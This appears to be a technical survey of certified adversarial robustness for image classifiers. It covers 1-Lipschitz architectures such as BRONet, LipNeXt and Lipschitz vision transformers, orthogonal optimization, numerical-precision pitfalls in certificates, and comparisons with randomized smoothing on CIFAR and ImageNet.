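In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 0.2 is just enough to certify a radius of 36/255. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is 1.26 at that point and only 0.31 at a margin of 1.5. Without the annealing factor, the slope would fall only from 0.92 to 0.66 between the same margins. Annealing therefore shifts training towards images whose certified radii are still small. On CIFAR-100, the annealed loss raised the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with cross-entropy.

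### What each change contributed on ImageNet

In BRONet for ImageNet, the first convolutions use Lipschitz regularization, as in LiResNet, and EMMA still controls them. The network then has eight block-reflector convolutions, a pooling layer, and eight Cholesky-orthogonalized dense layers. The pooling layer replaces each patch of a channel with its ℓ2 norm, which preserves the ℓ2 norm of the whole feature map.

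The table shows results without generated images. From the third row on, each row adds one change to the row above.

| Network | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, original (86M parameters) | 45.6% | 35.0% | not reported | not reported |
| LiResNet with dense layers (98M) | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| + logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
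| + ℓ2-norm pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| + block reflectors = BRONet (86M) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

The new loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained at 36/255, and the block reflectors for only 0.5. At 72/255 the reflectors add 1.1 points, so they matter more at larger radii. For a first run at 36/255, regularized convolutions with the new loss and pooling seem the better choice, since they lose half a point but avoid the Fourier transforms.

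Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that randomized smoothing has achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius. But smoothing needs about 100,000 extra forward passes per image.

### Time and memory by layer type

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of building a 1-Lipschitz convolution in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. They used the same basic architecture for all seven, tuned each method separately, and trained each network for 24 hours. The times below are calculated from the number of epochs each network completed in two hours on an A100. The accuracies are for their medium-sized networks, which have about 25 million parameters. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, here with 256 × 256 crops.

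| Layer | How it limits the Lipschitz constant | Minutes per CIFAR-10 epoch, medium / large (100M) | Certified at 36/255: CIFAR-10 / Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Residual layer with a specially scaled nonlinear branch | 0.2 / 0.6 | 65.1% / 82.4% |
| AOL | Rescales the weights by an upper bound | 0.3 / 1.4 | 61.0% / 79.9% |
| SLL | Combines CPL's branch with AOL's rescaling | 0.3 / 1.5 | 62.8% / 78.0% |
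| SOC | Adds up several repeated convolutions | 0.6 / 1.6 | 66.3% / 78.4% |
| BCOP | Builds the kernel from orthogonal matrices | 1.3 / 5.0 | 60.5% / 80.1% |
| Cayley | Inverts a matrix at every frequency | 1.7 / 7.1 | 61.0% / 71.7% |
| LOT | Finds an inverse square root at every frequency | 10.9 / out of memory | 58.7% / not reported |

Slower layers were not reliably more accurate. CPL was the fastest layer and came first on Imagenette and second on CIFAR-10. Unlike in an ordinary residual block, the form of CPL's nonlinear branch guarantees that the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz.

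The large LOT network did not fit on an 80 GB GPU. LOT runs ten steps of Newton's method at every frequency and must keep the intermediate matrices to compute gradients. Reducing the batch size does not help, because these matrices depend on the weights, not the images. For the same reason, the program transforms the weights only once per batch, so a larger batch reduces the compute per image.

Lai and colleagues timed the block reflector against SOC and LOT in a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100. At the largest width, an epoch with the block reflector took 1.2 times as long as with SOC but about a fifth as long as with LOT. Inference was almost eight times faster than with SOC, which repeats its convolutions for every image. On TinyImageNet, LOT ran out of memory at the two larger widths, but the block reflector did not.

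Training time also depends on n, the number of columns in V. In a BRONet with 512 channels on CIFAR-100, an epoch took 2.82 minutes with n = m/2 and 1.57 minutes with n = m/8. The smaller n gave higher certified accuracy at 36/255 (40.2% versus 39.7%) but lower standard accuracy. Lai and colleagues used n = m/2 on ImageNet, so a smaller value might save time there.

### Underfitting, vanishing gradients and numerical errors

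Ordinary networks often overfit, but *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) describes underfitting as generally the bigger problem for 1-Lipschitz networks. If certified accuracy is low on the training images too, stronger regularization will probably make it worse. Lai and colleagues removed weight decay on ImageNet because it reduced accuracy. Weaker image augmentation or a smaller training radius can also help. On TinyImageNet, however, Hu, Zou and colleagues added augmentation to prevent overfitting.

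A larger network helps only if there is time to train it. Training loss falls very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of epochs, according to the technical appendix to the layer comparison. After 24 hours of training on CIFAR-10, SOC certified 66.3% with the medium network but 65.4% with the large one.

Vanishing gradients are another risk in networks without shortcuts. If each of 50 layers shrinks the gradient by 20%, only about 0.001% of it reaches the first layer. Prach and colleagues left the Sandwich layer out of their main comparison for this reason. In a small test network that used this layer, the gradient norm fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first.

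Exact orthogonality prevents this shrinkage in the linear layers, but it may not be the most important property. AOL, CPL and SLL are not exactly orthogonal, yet they showed no sign of vanishing gradients. Prach and colleagues found that layers that can easily copy their input generally performed best, which fits LiResNet's advantage over plain convolutions.

Numerical errors can stop a run or, worse, invalidate its certificates. Long CPL runs sometimes produced undefined values, and SLL needed a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. LOT failed to produce orthogonal matrices from a common random initialization, even after 50 Newton steps.

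Half precision, a 16-bit number format, has a smaller range. Its largest value is 65,504, so the product of 16 layer constants of 2 overflows. Its smallest positive value is about 0.00000006, so many entries of a gradient as small as the Sandwich layer's would become zero. It is safer to compute matrix inverses, spectral norms and their product in at least 32-bit precision, even if the convolutions use 16 bits.

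Published code also needs checking. Hu, Leino and colleagues found an error in the public SLL code that made its layers exceed their supposed Lipschitz bound, and Prach and colleagues found that the code for another method, ECO, did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their network. A simple test is to pass a batch of images through the network and measure the average squared distance of each layer's outputs from their mean. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, this value cannot rise from one layer to the next. Passing the test does not prove that the bound holds, so it is also worth running power iteration to convergence on every linear layer after training.

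## Training a Lipschitz network with a billion parameters

LiResNet and BRONet have fewer than 100 million parameters, and both need extra computation to control their Lipschitz constants. LiResNet uses power iteration, while BRONet uses Fourier transforms and matrix inverses. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoids all of these. It has no convolutions, and its optimizer keeps the weight matrices orthogonal during training. The largest version has two billion parameters and certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

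### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

Most earlier orthogonal layers learn an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every training step, which requires computing gradients through the conversion. LipNeXt instead stores and updates the orthogonal matrix X itself. Brau and colleagues classify this as manifold optimization. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and each update moves X along it.

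Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and η the learning rate. One update is

S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), X ← X exp(−ηS).

The matrix S contains the part of the gradient that points along the surface. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, turns every skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. Since the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, X stays on the surface.

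For example, take X = I, G = [[0.2, 0.5], [−0.1, 0.3]] and η = 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent gives [[0.98, −0.05], [0.01, 0.97]], whose columns no longer have length 1. The update above uses −ηS = [[0, −0.03], [0.03, 0]]. The exponential of this matrix is a rotation by 0.03 radians, which preserves lengths.

LipNeXt uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each entry of the update by the typical size of its past gradients. Applying Adam to the skew-symmetric matrix S keeps the update skew-symmetric, because mirrored entries always have the same size. The paper's pseudocode omits the skew-symmetric step, so a new implementation should follow the formula.

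### Truncation, projection and averaging

Computing the exact exponential of a large matrix at every step would take too long, so Hu and colleagues truncate its power series when the update A is small. They measure the size of A by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and chose the thresholds empirically.

| Frobenius norm of A | What the program computes |
|---|---|
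| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | the exact exponential |

They estimate that each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications, which depends on the updates being small. Adam can make each entry of an update about as large as the learning rate η. With η = 0.001, a 4,096 × 4,096 update with entries of that size has a Frobenius norm of 4.1. The short series apply only if typical entries are less than a quarter of that size, so logging how often a run falls back on the exact exponential is worthwhile.

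Cutting the series short makes X slightly non-orthogonal. In the example, the shortest series stretches every vector by a factor of 1.0000001. At the 0.05 threshold, the stretch is at most 0.00002% per step, or 0.024% over the 1,251 steps of an ImageNet epoch with batches of 1,024 images. The two longer series shrink vectors slightly, which does not endanger the certificate. At the end of each epoch, the program removes the accumulated error by computing the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replacing X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

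LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, the averaging method that LiResNet used. Averaging two different orthogonal matrices entry by entry does not give an orthogonal matrix. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt therefore adds up the updates from several steps, goes back to the matrix it had before those steps, and applies half of the sum, which in this example gives a 45-degree rotation. With many dimensions, the result is only approximately halfway between the two matrices, but it is close when the updates are small.

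### Replacing convolutions with shifts

Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update that acts directly on a convolution's kernel. LipNeXt instead combines neighbouring positions with a shift. One sixteenth of the channels move one position to the left, and equal shares move right, up and down. The other three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the map on one side re-enter on the opposite side, so the shift only reorders numbers and preserves lengths exactly.

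A LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is now the feature map, S the shift, R and M orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, b a bias and σ the activation. R lets the network learn which combinations of channels to shift. Because the shift wraps around, it treats every position alike, so the block first adds a learned value p for each position. Adding p or b does not change the distance between two inputs. Each block combines only adjacent positions, but a stack of blocks can combine distant ones.

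Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. If such a convolution wraps around at the edges, moves one pixel at a time and preserves all distances, its kernel must have exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so the convolution can only shift each channel and possibly flip its sign.

A one-dimensional kernel shows why. An image with a single pixel of value 1 produces a copy of the kernel, so the squares of the kernel's entries must add up to 1. Now place two such pixels so that their copies overlap only where the last nonzero entry of one meets the first nonzero entry of the other. The input has a squared length of 2, but the output has

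2 + 2 × first entry × last entry.

The two must be equal, so the product must be zero. This is impossible if the kernel has two or more nonzero entries. For the kernel (0.6, 0.8), two adjacent pixels of value 1 give (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), which has a squared length of 2.96 instead of 2.

The theorem holds only if the kernel is small compared with the image, a condition the paper does not state. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every length, because its copies overlap on both sides. Copies of a 3 × 3 kernel cannot overlap this way on a map at least five positions wide and high, so the theorem holds at the sizes used in practice. The theorem does not apply to ordinary convolutions, which mix channels, and BRONet's orthogonal convolutions are not simple shifts.

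### Activation, pooling and ablations

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Neither operation can increase the distance between two inputs. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, β-Abs reproduces MinMax, because the larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2 and the smaller is (a + b − |a − b|)/2. The default is β = 0.75. The paper's sample code multiplies β by the image height instead of the number of channels, which would leave almost all channels of a wide network linear.

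After the last block, LipNeXt uses the same ℓ2 pooling as BRONet, but applies it to each whole channel instead of patch by patch. Average pooling is also 1-Lipschitz, but it discards much more of the signal. For a feature that is 1 at one of 256 positions and 0 elsewhere, ℓ2 pooling returns 1 and averaging returns 0.004.

Hu and colleagues removed or changed these parts one at a time in a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10.

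| Version | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| No projection after each epoch | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| No averaging of updates | 84.4% | 72.4% |
| No shift | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| Every channel shifted | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| No learned position values | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| MinMax activation | 84.4% | 72.7% |
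| β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% |

The shift is essential, and keeping most channels in place also matters. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel removes information about absolute position. The other changes lower accuracy by about one point or less, and part of that could be variation between runs. The projection is worth keeping whatever its effect on accuracy, because without it orthogonality errors can build up throughout training.

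### ImageNet accuracy and training time

LipNeXt for ImageNet has 32 blocks. Its R and M matrices hold 1.07 billion parameters with 4,096 channels and 2.15 billion with 5,792. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each test radius, using the EMMA loss and raising the training radius to at most 1.5 times the test radius. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The times are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The largest network ran on two machines, so its time is converted to the one-machine equivalent.

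| Network | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with generated images | not reported | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt has 3.6 points higher certified accuracy than BRONet trained on the same data, but only 0.5 points higher than BRONet trained with generated images. Its standard accuracy is 7.7 and 4.7 points higher, respectively. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, and its standard accuracy is more than twice as high.

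If training lasts 400 epochs, as it did for LiResNet, the larger network takes about five days to train on eight H100s. Training one network for each radius takes about ten days.

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster than BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, partly because LipNeXt can use bfloat16. This 16-bit format covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only eight significant binary digits. Each number takes half the memory, and modern GPUs multiply matrices much faster in this format. LipNeXt consists mainly of matrix multiplications that preserve length, so its values do not explode or vanish with depth. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit precision. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which the main training frameworks do not support in such a compact format.

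### Randomized smoothing at radius 1

Randomized smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images at this radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy of 52.4% at radius 1 and 74.4% at radius zero for a method by Carlini and colleagues, which uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove the added noise before a pretrained classifier labels the image. The paper's own method, which chooses the noise level for each image, certifies 48.0% at radius 1. Both methods certify more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images, but the sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, far smaller than the gap. The pretrained models may explain part of the gap, since LipNeXt is trained from scratch.

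The certified radius in smoothing is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires p to be at least 97.7%. Sun and colleagues estimate p from 10,000 copies and accept a failure probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower bound is 99.93% and the radius 1.6, which explains why the method by Carlini and colleagues certifies nothing at radius 2 with this noise level.

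A failure probability of 0.001 means that, among 50,000 images, the lower bound may be too high for about 50. Some of these certificates may still be correct, but nobody knows which ones are false. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses. However, a much lower failure probability is practical. When all the copies agree, reducing it from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes only twice as many copies for the same radius.

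The compute needed per prediction is the bigger practical obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 100,000 copies each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or 108 seconds per image. LipNeXt needs one forward pass per image. Even at its training speed, the two-billion-parameter version would process the same images in 42 seconds on eight H100s, or about 0.1 GPU-hours.

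Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that smoothing requires, but the faster methods change the guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the class probabilities and calibrates it once on held-out data. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) treat most of the network as linear around each image and sample from an approximate distribution of its outputs. They report nearly tenfold savings and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. However, their confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for the error of the linear approximation, so their guarantee seems weaker than the standard one.

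LipNeXt is more practical for a system that must certify every input immediately. If the system can take several seconds or minutes per image, smoothing is much more accurate.

### Lipschitz constants that are too small

A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic only if the Lipschitz constant it uses is a true upper bound. Power iteration cannot provide such a bound, however many steps it runs. For the matrix M = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]] from the previous section, its first estimate was 1.204, below the true spectral norm of 1.281. In a network with 12 such layers, stopping after one iteration would make the certified radii 2.1 times too large.

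Gram iteration approaches the constant from above. Its first estimate is the Frobenius norm of M, which is never smaller than the largest singular value. It then replaces M with MᵀM, which squares all the singular values, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. Each repetition squares the singular values again and adds another square root. As the largest singular value comes to dominate, the estimate tightens:

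1.500, 1.323, 1.284, 1.281.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Gram iteration in a certifier whose code they proved correct. They also examined the reference code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), the paper that introduced GloRo, and found three ways to make it issue false certificates:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 0.000000001 to the length of each vector in power iteration. With very small weights, this made the estimated Lipschitz constant far too low.
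- If all the class scores were equal, the code certified the prediction at every radius, although a tie lies exactly on the boundary between classes.
- With even smaller weights, rounding reduced the estimated constant to zero, so the code certified everything.

To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST classifier and doubled those of the next. This barely changed what the network computed, but the GloRo code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial images within that radius for 8,682 of the supposedly certified images.

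These faults do not invalidate GloRo's usual results. On normally trained networks, the verified certifier gave almost the same certified accuracy as the original code, with 95.40% instead of 95.41% on MNIST and 35.95% instead of 36.17% on CIFAR-10. But the verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it took 19 hours to compute the constants for the small CIFAR-10 network. It also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

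### Rounding inside the network

Computers round the result of almost every operation in a network. Two nearly identical inputs can round to values a fixed distance apart, so the rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this rounding produces false certificates even when the certifier calculates exactly.

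Murray found false certificates for ordinary 32-bit networks, but only at radii below about 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found none for these networks at the usual radii. In half precision (float16), false certificates occurred at radii of up to 0.009. Someone who controls the weights can cause them at much larger radii. Murray added a bias of one million to each unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This change has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but it leaves large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The search then found false certificates for 24 test images at radius 0.3, and a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370.

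Murray's solution is to require a larger margin. The network's margin must exceed

L × ε + rounding error at the image + largest rounding error in the ball,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Murray proves upper bounds on both errors from the weights and the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the stricter condition lowered certified accuracy on MNIST only from 95.40% to 95.17%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered it from 35.95% to 16.96%. Extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic brought the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 27.52%.

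The loss is greater when image vectors are long relative to the certified radius. For CIFAR-10, the image's length plus the radius is 207 times the radius. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many pixels and is about seven times as long, so at the same radius the ratio would be around 1,450. The worst-case bounds could therefore cause a very large loss on ImageNet.

They are also useful only if the width of each layer, multiplied by the format's largest relative rounding error, is far below 1. For LipNeXt's 5,792 channels, this product is 0.0003 in 32-bit arithmetic but 22.6 in bfloat16. GPUs usually sum bfloat16 products in 32-bit precision, so the real errors are probably much smaller, but Murray's theorem gives no useful guarantee for such a run. In float16, Murray's certifier could not certify any images, even for much narrower networks.

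Rounding to bfloat16 can also undo the orthogonality that the optimizer maintains. For example, a 30-degree rotation contains the entries 0.8660 and 0.5. Bfloat16 rounds the first to 0.8672, so the rounded matrix stretches every vector by 0.1%. If 64 matrices, two for each LipNeXt block, all stretched the same vector by this much, the network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.067 instead of 1, and certified radii would be 6.7% too large. Correcting such an error would lower LipNeXt's certified accuracy by about 0.7 points, judging by how BRONet's falls between 36/255 and 72/255. Most of LipNeXt's result would remain, but the loss would exceed its 0.5-point lead over BRONet with generated images. Hu and colleagues give no rounding bound for their final networks, and Brau and colleagues also point out that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

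### Checking a low-precision run

The certificate should apply to the network that will run. After the last training step, it is safest to project every matrix once more in 64-bit precision, store the result in 32-bit precision and measure both accuracies again with those weights. If the deployed network will use bfloat16, the checks must use the rounded weights, including any matrices that the program multiplies together in advance, such as M and Rᵀ.

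The next step is to compute an upper bound on the largest singular value of each stored matrix and use the product of these bounds instead of the assumed constant of 1. Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proved bound on its rounding error, which reduced the time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. Twelve iterations on LipNeXt's 64 largest matrices would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is negligible compared with training.

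The margins need an allowance for rounding too. Running the same weights in 64-bit arithmetic and comparing the class scores shows how large the error is at each test image. This is good evidence but not a proof, because the error may be larger elsewhere in the ball. Murray's theorem covers the whole ball, but only for fully connected networks with simple activations, so someone would have to extend it to LipNeXt's shifts and ℓ2 pooling. Until then, LipNeXt's certificates are proofs only for the network computed in exact arithmetic, though they are strong evidence that the rounded network is robust as well.

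Finally, the certifier should reject ties, undefined values and zero Lipschitz constants, and it should never accept a constant supplied with downloaded weights. A useful last test is to run an attack on the certified images in the deployed number format. Any success inside a certified radius proves that something in the pipeline is wrong, although passing the test does not prove the certificates correct.

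## Getting certificates from vision transformers

Transformers dominate large-scale machine learning, but LipNeXt, the largest network in the previous section, does not use attention, the defining operation of transformers. Hu and colleagues left attention out because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. The weight matrix alone limits how fast a linear layer's output can change, but attention computes some of its weights from the input, so it can become more sensitive as the input grows.

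### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens, and many designs add one more that collects information for the final classification. From each token xᵢ, self-attention computes a query qᵢ = xᵢW_Q, a key kᵢ = xᵢW_K and a value vᵢ = xᵢW_V. It then compares every query with every key:

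Pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of a query. The first formula, the softmax, turns the scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d into positive weights that add up to 1, so each output is a weighted average of the values. Most transformers run several such "heads" side by side and combine their outputs.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. A case with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, set all the weight matrices to 1, and take the tokens 0, s and −s. The first query is 0, so all its scores are 0 and the first output is the plain average, which is 0. If the first token rises to t, its scores become t², ts and −ts, and the weight moves towards the token s. At t = 0, the first output changes at a rate of

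1/3 + 2s²/3.

The second term is the variance of the tokens. The rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 10, raising the first token by 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the rate for every input.

Pixel values are bounded, which makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite. Kim and colleagues warn that this may not help, because the constant then depends on the range of the inputs, and in later layers that range depends on the weights of all earlier layers. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds for attention grow with both the number of tokens and the size of the input. A bound that only has to hold near one image can be smaller, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proposes such a bound.

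### Layer normalization

Transformers also apply layer normalization to each token. It subtracts the mean of the token's entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are almost equal, the division magnifies tiny differences.

With ε = 0.000001, moving a token from (0, 0) to (0.001, −0.001) moves the layer normalization output from (0, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), which is 707 times as far. For even smaller changes, the factor approaches 1/√ε = 1,000. A 12-block vision transformer usually has two of these layers per block, and multiplying a factor of 1,000 for each of the 24 layers gives 10⁷².

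Kim and colleagues prove that layer normalization has a finite Lipschitz constant, with a bound proportional to 1/√ε. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls it non-Lipschitz because its formula omits ε. The difference hardly matters for certification, since a factor of 1,000 per layer also makes the bound useless.

### Attention based on distances

Kim and colleagues replaced the product of query and key with the negative squared distance between them, so that

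Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d).

A distant token now receives almost no weight. In the three-token example, the first output never changes more than about 1.7 times as fast as the first token, however large s is. The proof requires queries and keys to share one weight matrix, and each head needs an extra multiplication by a matrix built from those weights.

This attention has a finite constant for all inputs, but the proved bound is large. For N tokens, the ℓ2 bound is

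(√N/√d) × (4φ⁻¹(N − 1) + 1) × √(Σ ‖W_Q‖²‖W_V‖²) × ‖W_O‖,

where φ(x) = x·exp(x + 1), the sum runs over the heads, and W_O is the matrix that combines them. Take 197 tokens and three heads with d = 64, as in a very small vision transformer. Even if every matrix has a norm of 1, the bound for one layer is 41. The shortcut around the layer raises it to 42, and 12 such layers give 3 × 10¹⁹. The true constant may be much smaller, as Kim and colleagues leave open whether the factor √N is necessary.

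They measured the drop in accuracy when predicting the next character of a text. With eight layers and a fixed learning rate, the test loss was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.024 for distance-based attention. Dividing each attention layer by its bound raised the loss to 1.079, but using 16 layers lowered it to 1.029. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond ten layers in this setting. The experiments concerned stability and invertible networks, and the paper reports no certified accuracy.

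### LipsFormer and enforced constants

Qi and colleagues rebuilt the whole transformer from Lipschitz parts. Their CenterNorm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Their attention rescales queries, keys and values to a length of at most 1, which limits the scores. Each residual branch has a small learned weight α, so a block computes x + αf(x).

If a network has M blocks, α = 1/M, and no branch has a constant above κ, the whole network has a constant of at most

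(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ.

For κ = 1, e^κ is only 2.72, but the proved bound for their attention is far higher. Its largest term is 2N(N − 1)ντ‖W_K‖/√ε, where ν and τ scale the output and the scores, and ε again prevents division by zero. Swin, one of the transformers they modified, applies attention within windows of 49 tokens, so N = 49. With their setting of τ = 12, and with ν and ‖W_K‖ equal to 1, the term is 56,448/√ε, which makes e^κ too large to certify anything.

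LipsFormer also guarantees its bound only at the start of training, though Qi and colleagues point out that limiting certain scale factors would extend the guarantee to the whole run. They aimed to make training stable, and succeeded. The smallest Swin version of LipsFormer reached 82.7% standard accuracy on ImageNet without the usual gradual increase in learning rate, compared with 81.3% for the original Swin. In a shorter test, putting ordinary attention back made training diverge. They report no certified accuracy.

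*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) enforces a Lipschitz bound throughout training, but for language models. Matching an ordinary model's accuracy required a bound far too large for a useful certificate. This is partly because of residual connections, since each block x + f(x) can double a change in its input even if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The weighted average (1 − α)x + αf(x) avoids this growth, but a small α limits the influence of f, and a large α weakens the shortcut.

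### CertViT and pre-trained transformers

Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, started from transformers that others had already trained on ImageNet. They swapped ordinary attention for the distance-based kind and trained the new layers for 40 to 70 epochs while keeping the rest of the encoder fixed. They then alternated between two steps for each layer:

1. Move every weight towards zero by a fixed amount β, and set it to zero if it is smaller than that. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.06 becomes 0.
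2. Adjust the weights so that the layer's outputs on the training data stay close to the original ones.

This procedure treats each layer independently, so a cluster can process the layers in parallel. A final round of fine-tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy.

The table shows five of the 14 ImageNet networks, with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The required margin is √2 times the constant times the radius.

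| Network | Constant before | Constant after | Required margin | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10.9 | 2.2 | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| DeiT-T | 5 × 10²⁷ | 13.6 | 2.7 | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 72.9 | 14.6 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 1,720 | 343 | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% |
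| ViT-L/16 | 1.6 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁸ | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% |

Of the 14 networks, only the two smallest, with 5.2 million parameters each, have any certified images, although larger ViT models generally withstand the attack better. Gupta and Verma attribute the lack of certificates to a loose bound that grows with depth and the number of parameters.

Applying the same procedure to plain convolutional networks on smaller datasets isolates the effect of the architecture. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network certified 69.1% of the images, compared with 33.1% for a transformer. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 26.3% for the convolutional network and 2.3% for the transformer.

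Even the two positive ImageNet results need caution. Gupta and Verma give bounds for the attention, linear and convolutional layers but none for layer normalization. If the networks kept those layers, the stated constants may be too small and the certificates invalid. A constant of 10.9 over 12 blocks also means an average factor of only 1.22 per block, which is very low for an attention layer and a two-layer network with their shortcuts. The transformer also certified ten times as many images on ImageNet as on TinyImageNet, which is odd because the two constants were similar and TinyImageNet has only a fifth as many classes.

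### Shifts in place of attention

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) avoided the problem by starting from ShiftViT, a transformer-like network that moves some channels to neighbouring positions instead of computing attention. LipNeXt later used the same idea.

The rest of LipShiFT combines CenterNorm, the MinMax activation, LiResNet's linear residual blocks and the EMMA loss, all covered in earlier sections. Menon and colleagues trained each network on a single RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory, for 500 epochs in the main experiments. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255.

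| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT (distance-based attention) | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% | 57.9% / 21.7% |
| LipShiFT (shifts) | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% | not reported |
| LipShiFT with generated images | 73.6% / 65.2% | 44.5% / 35.8% | not reported | not reported |
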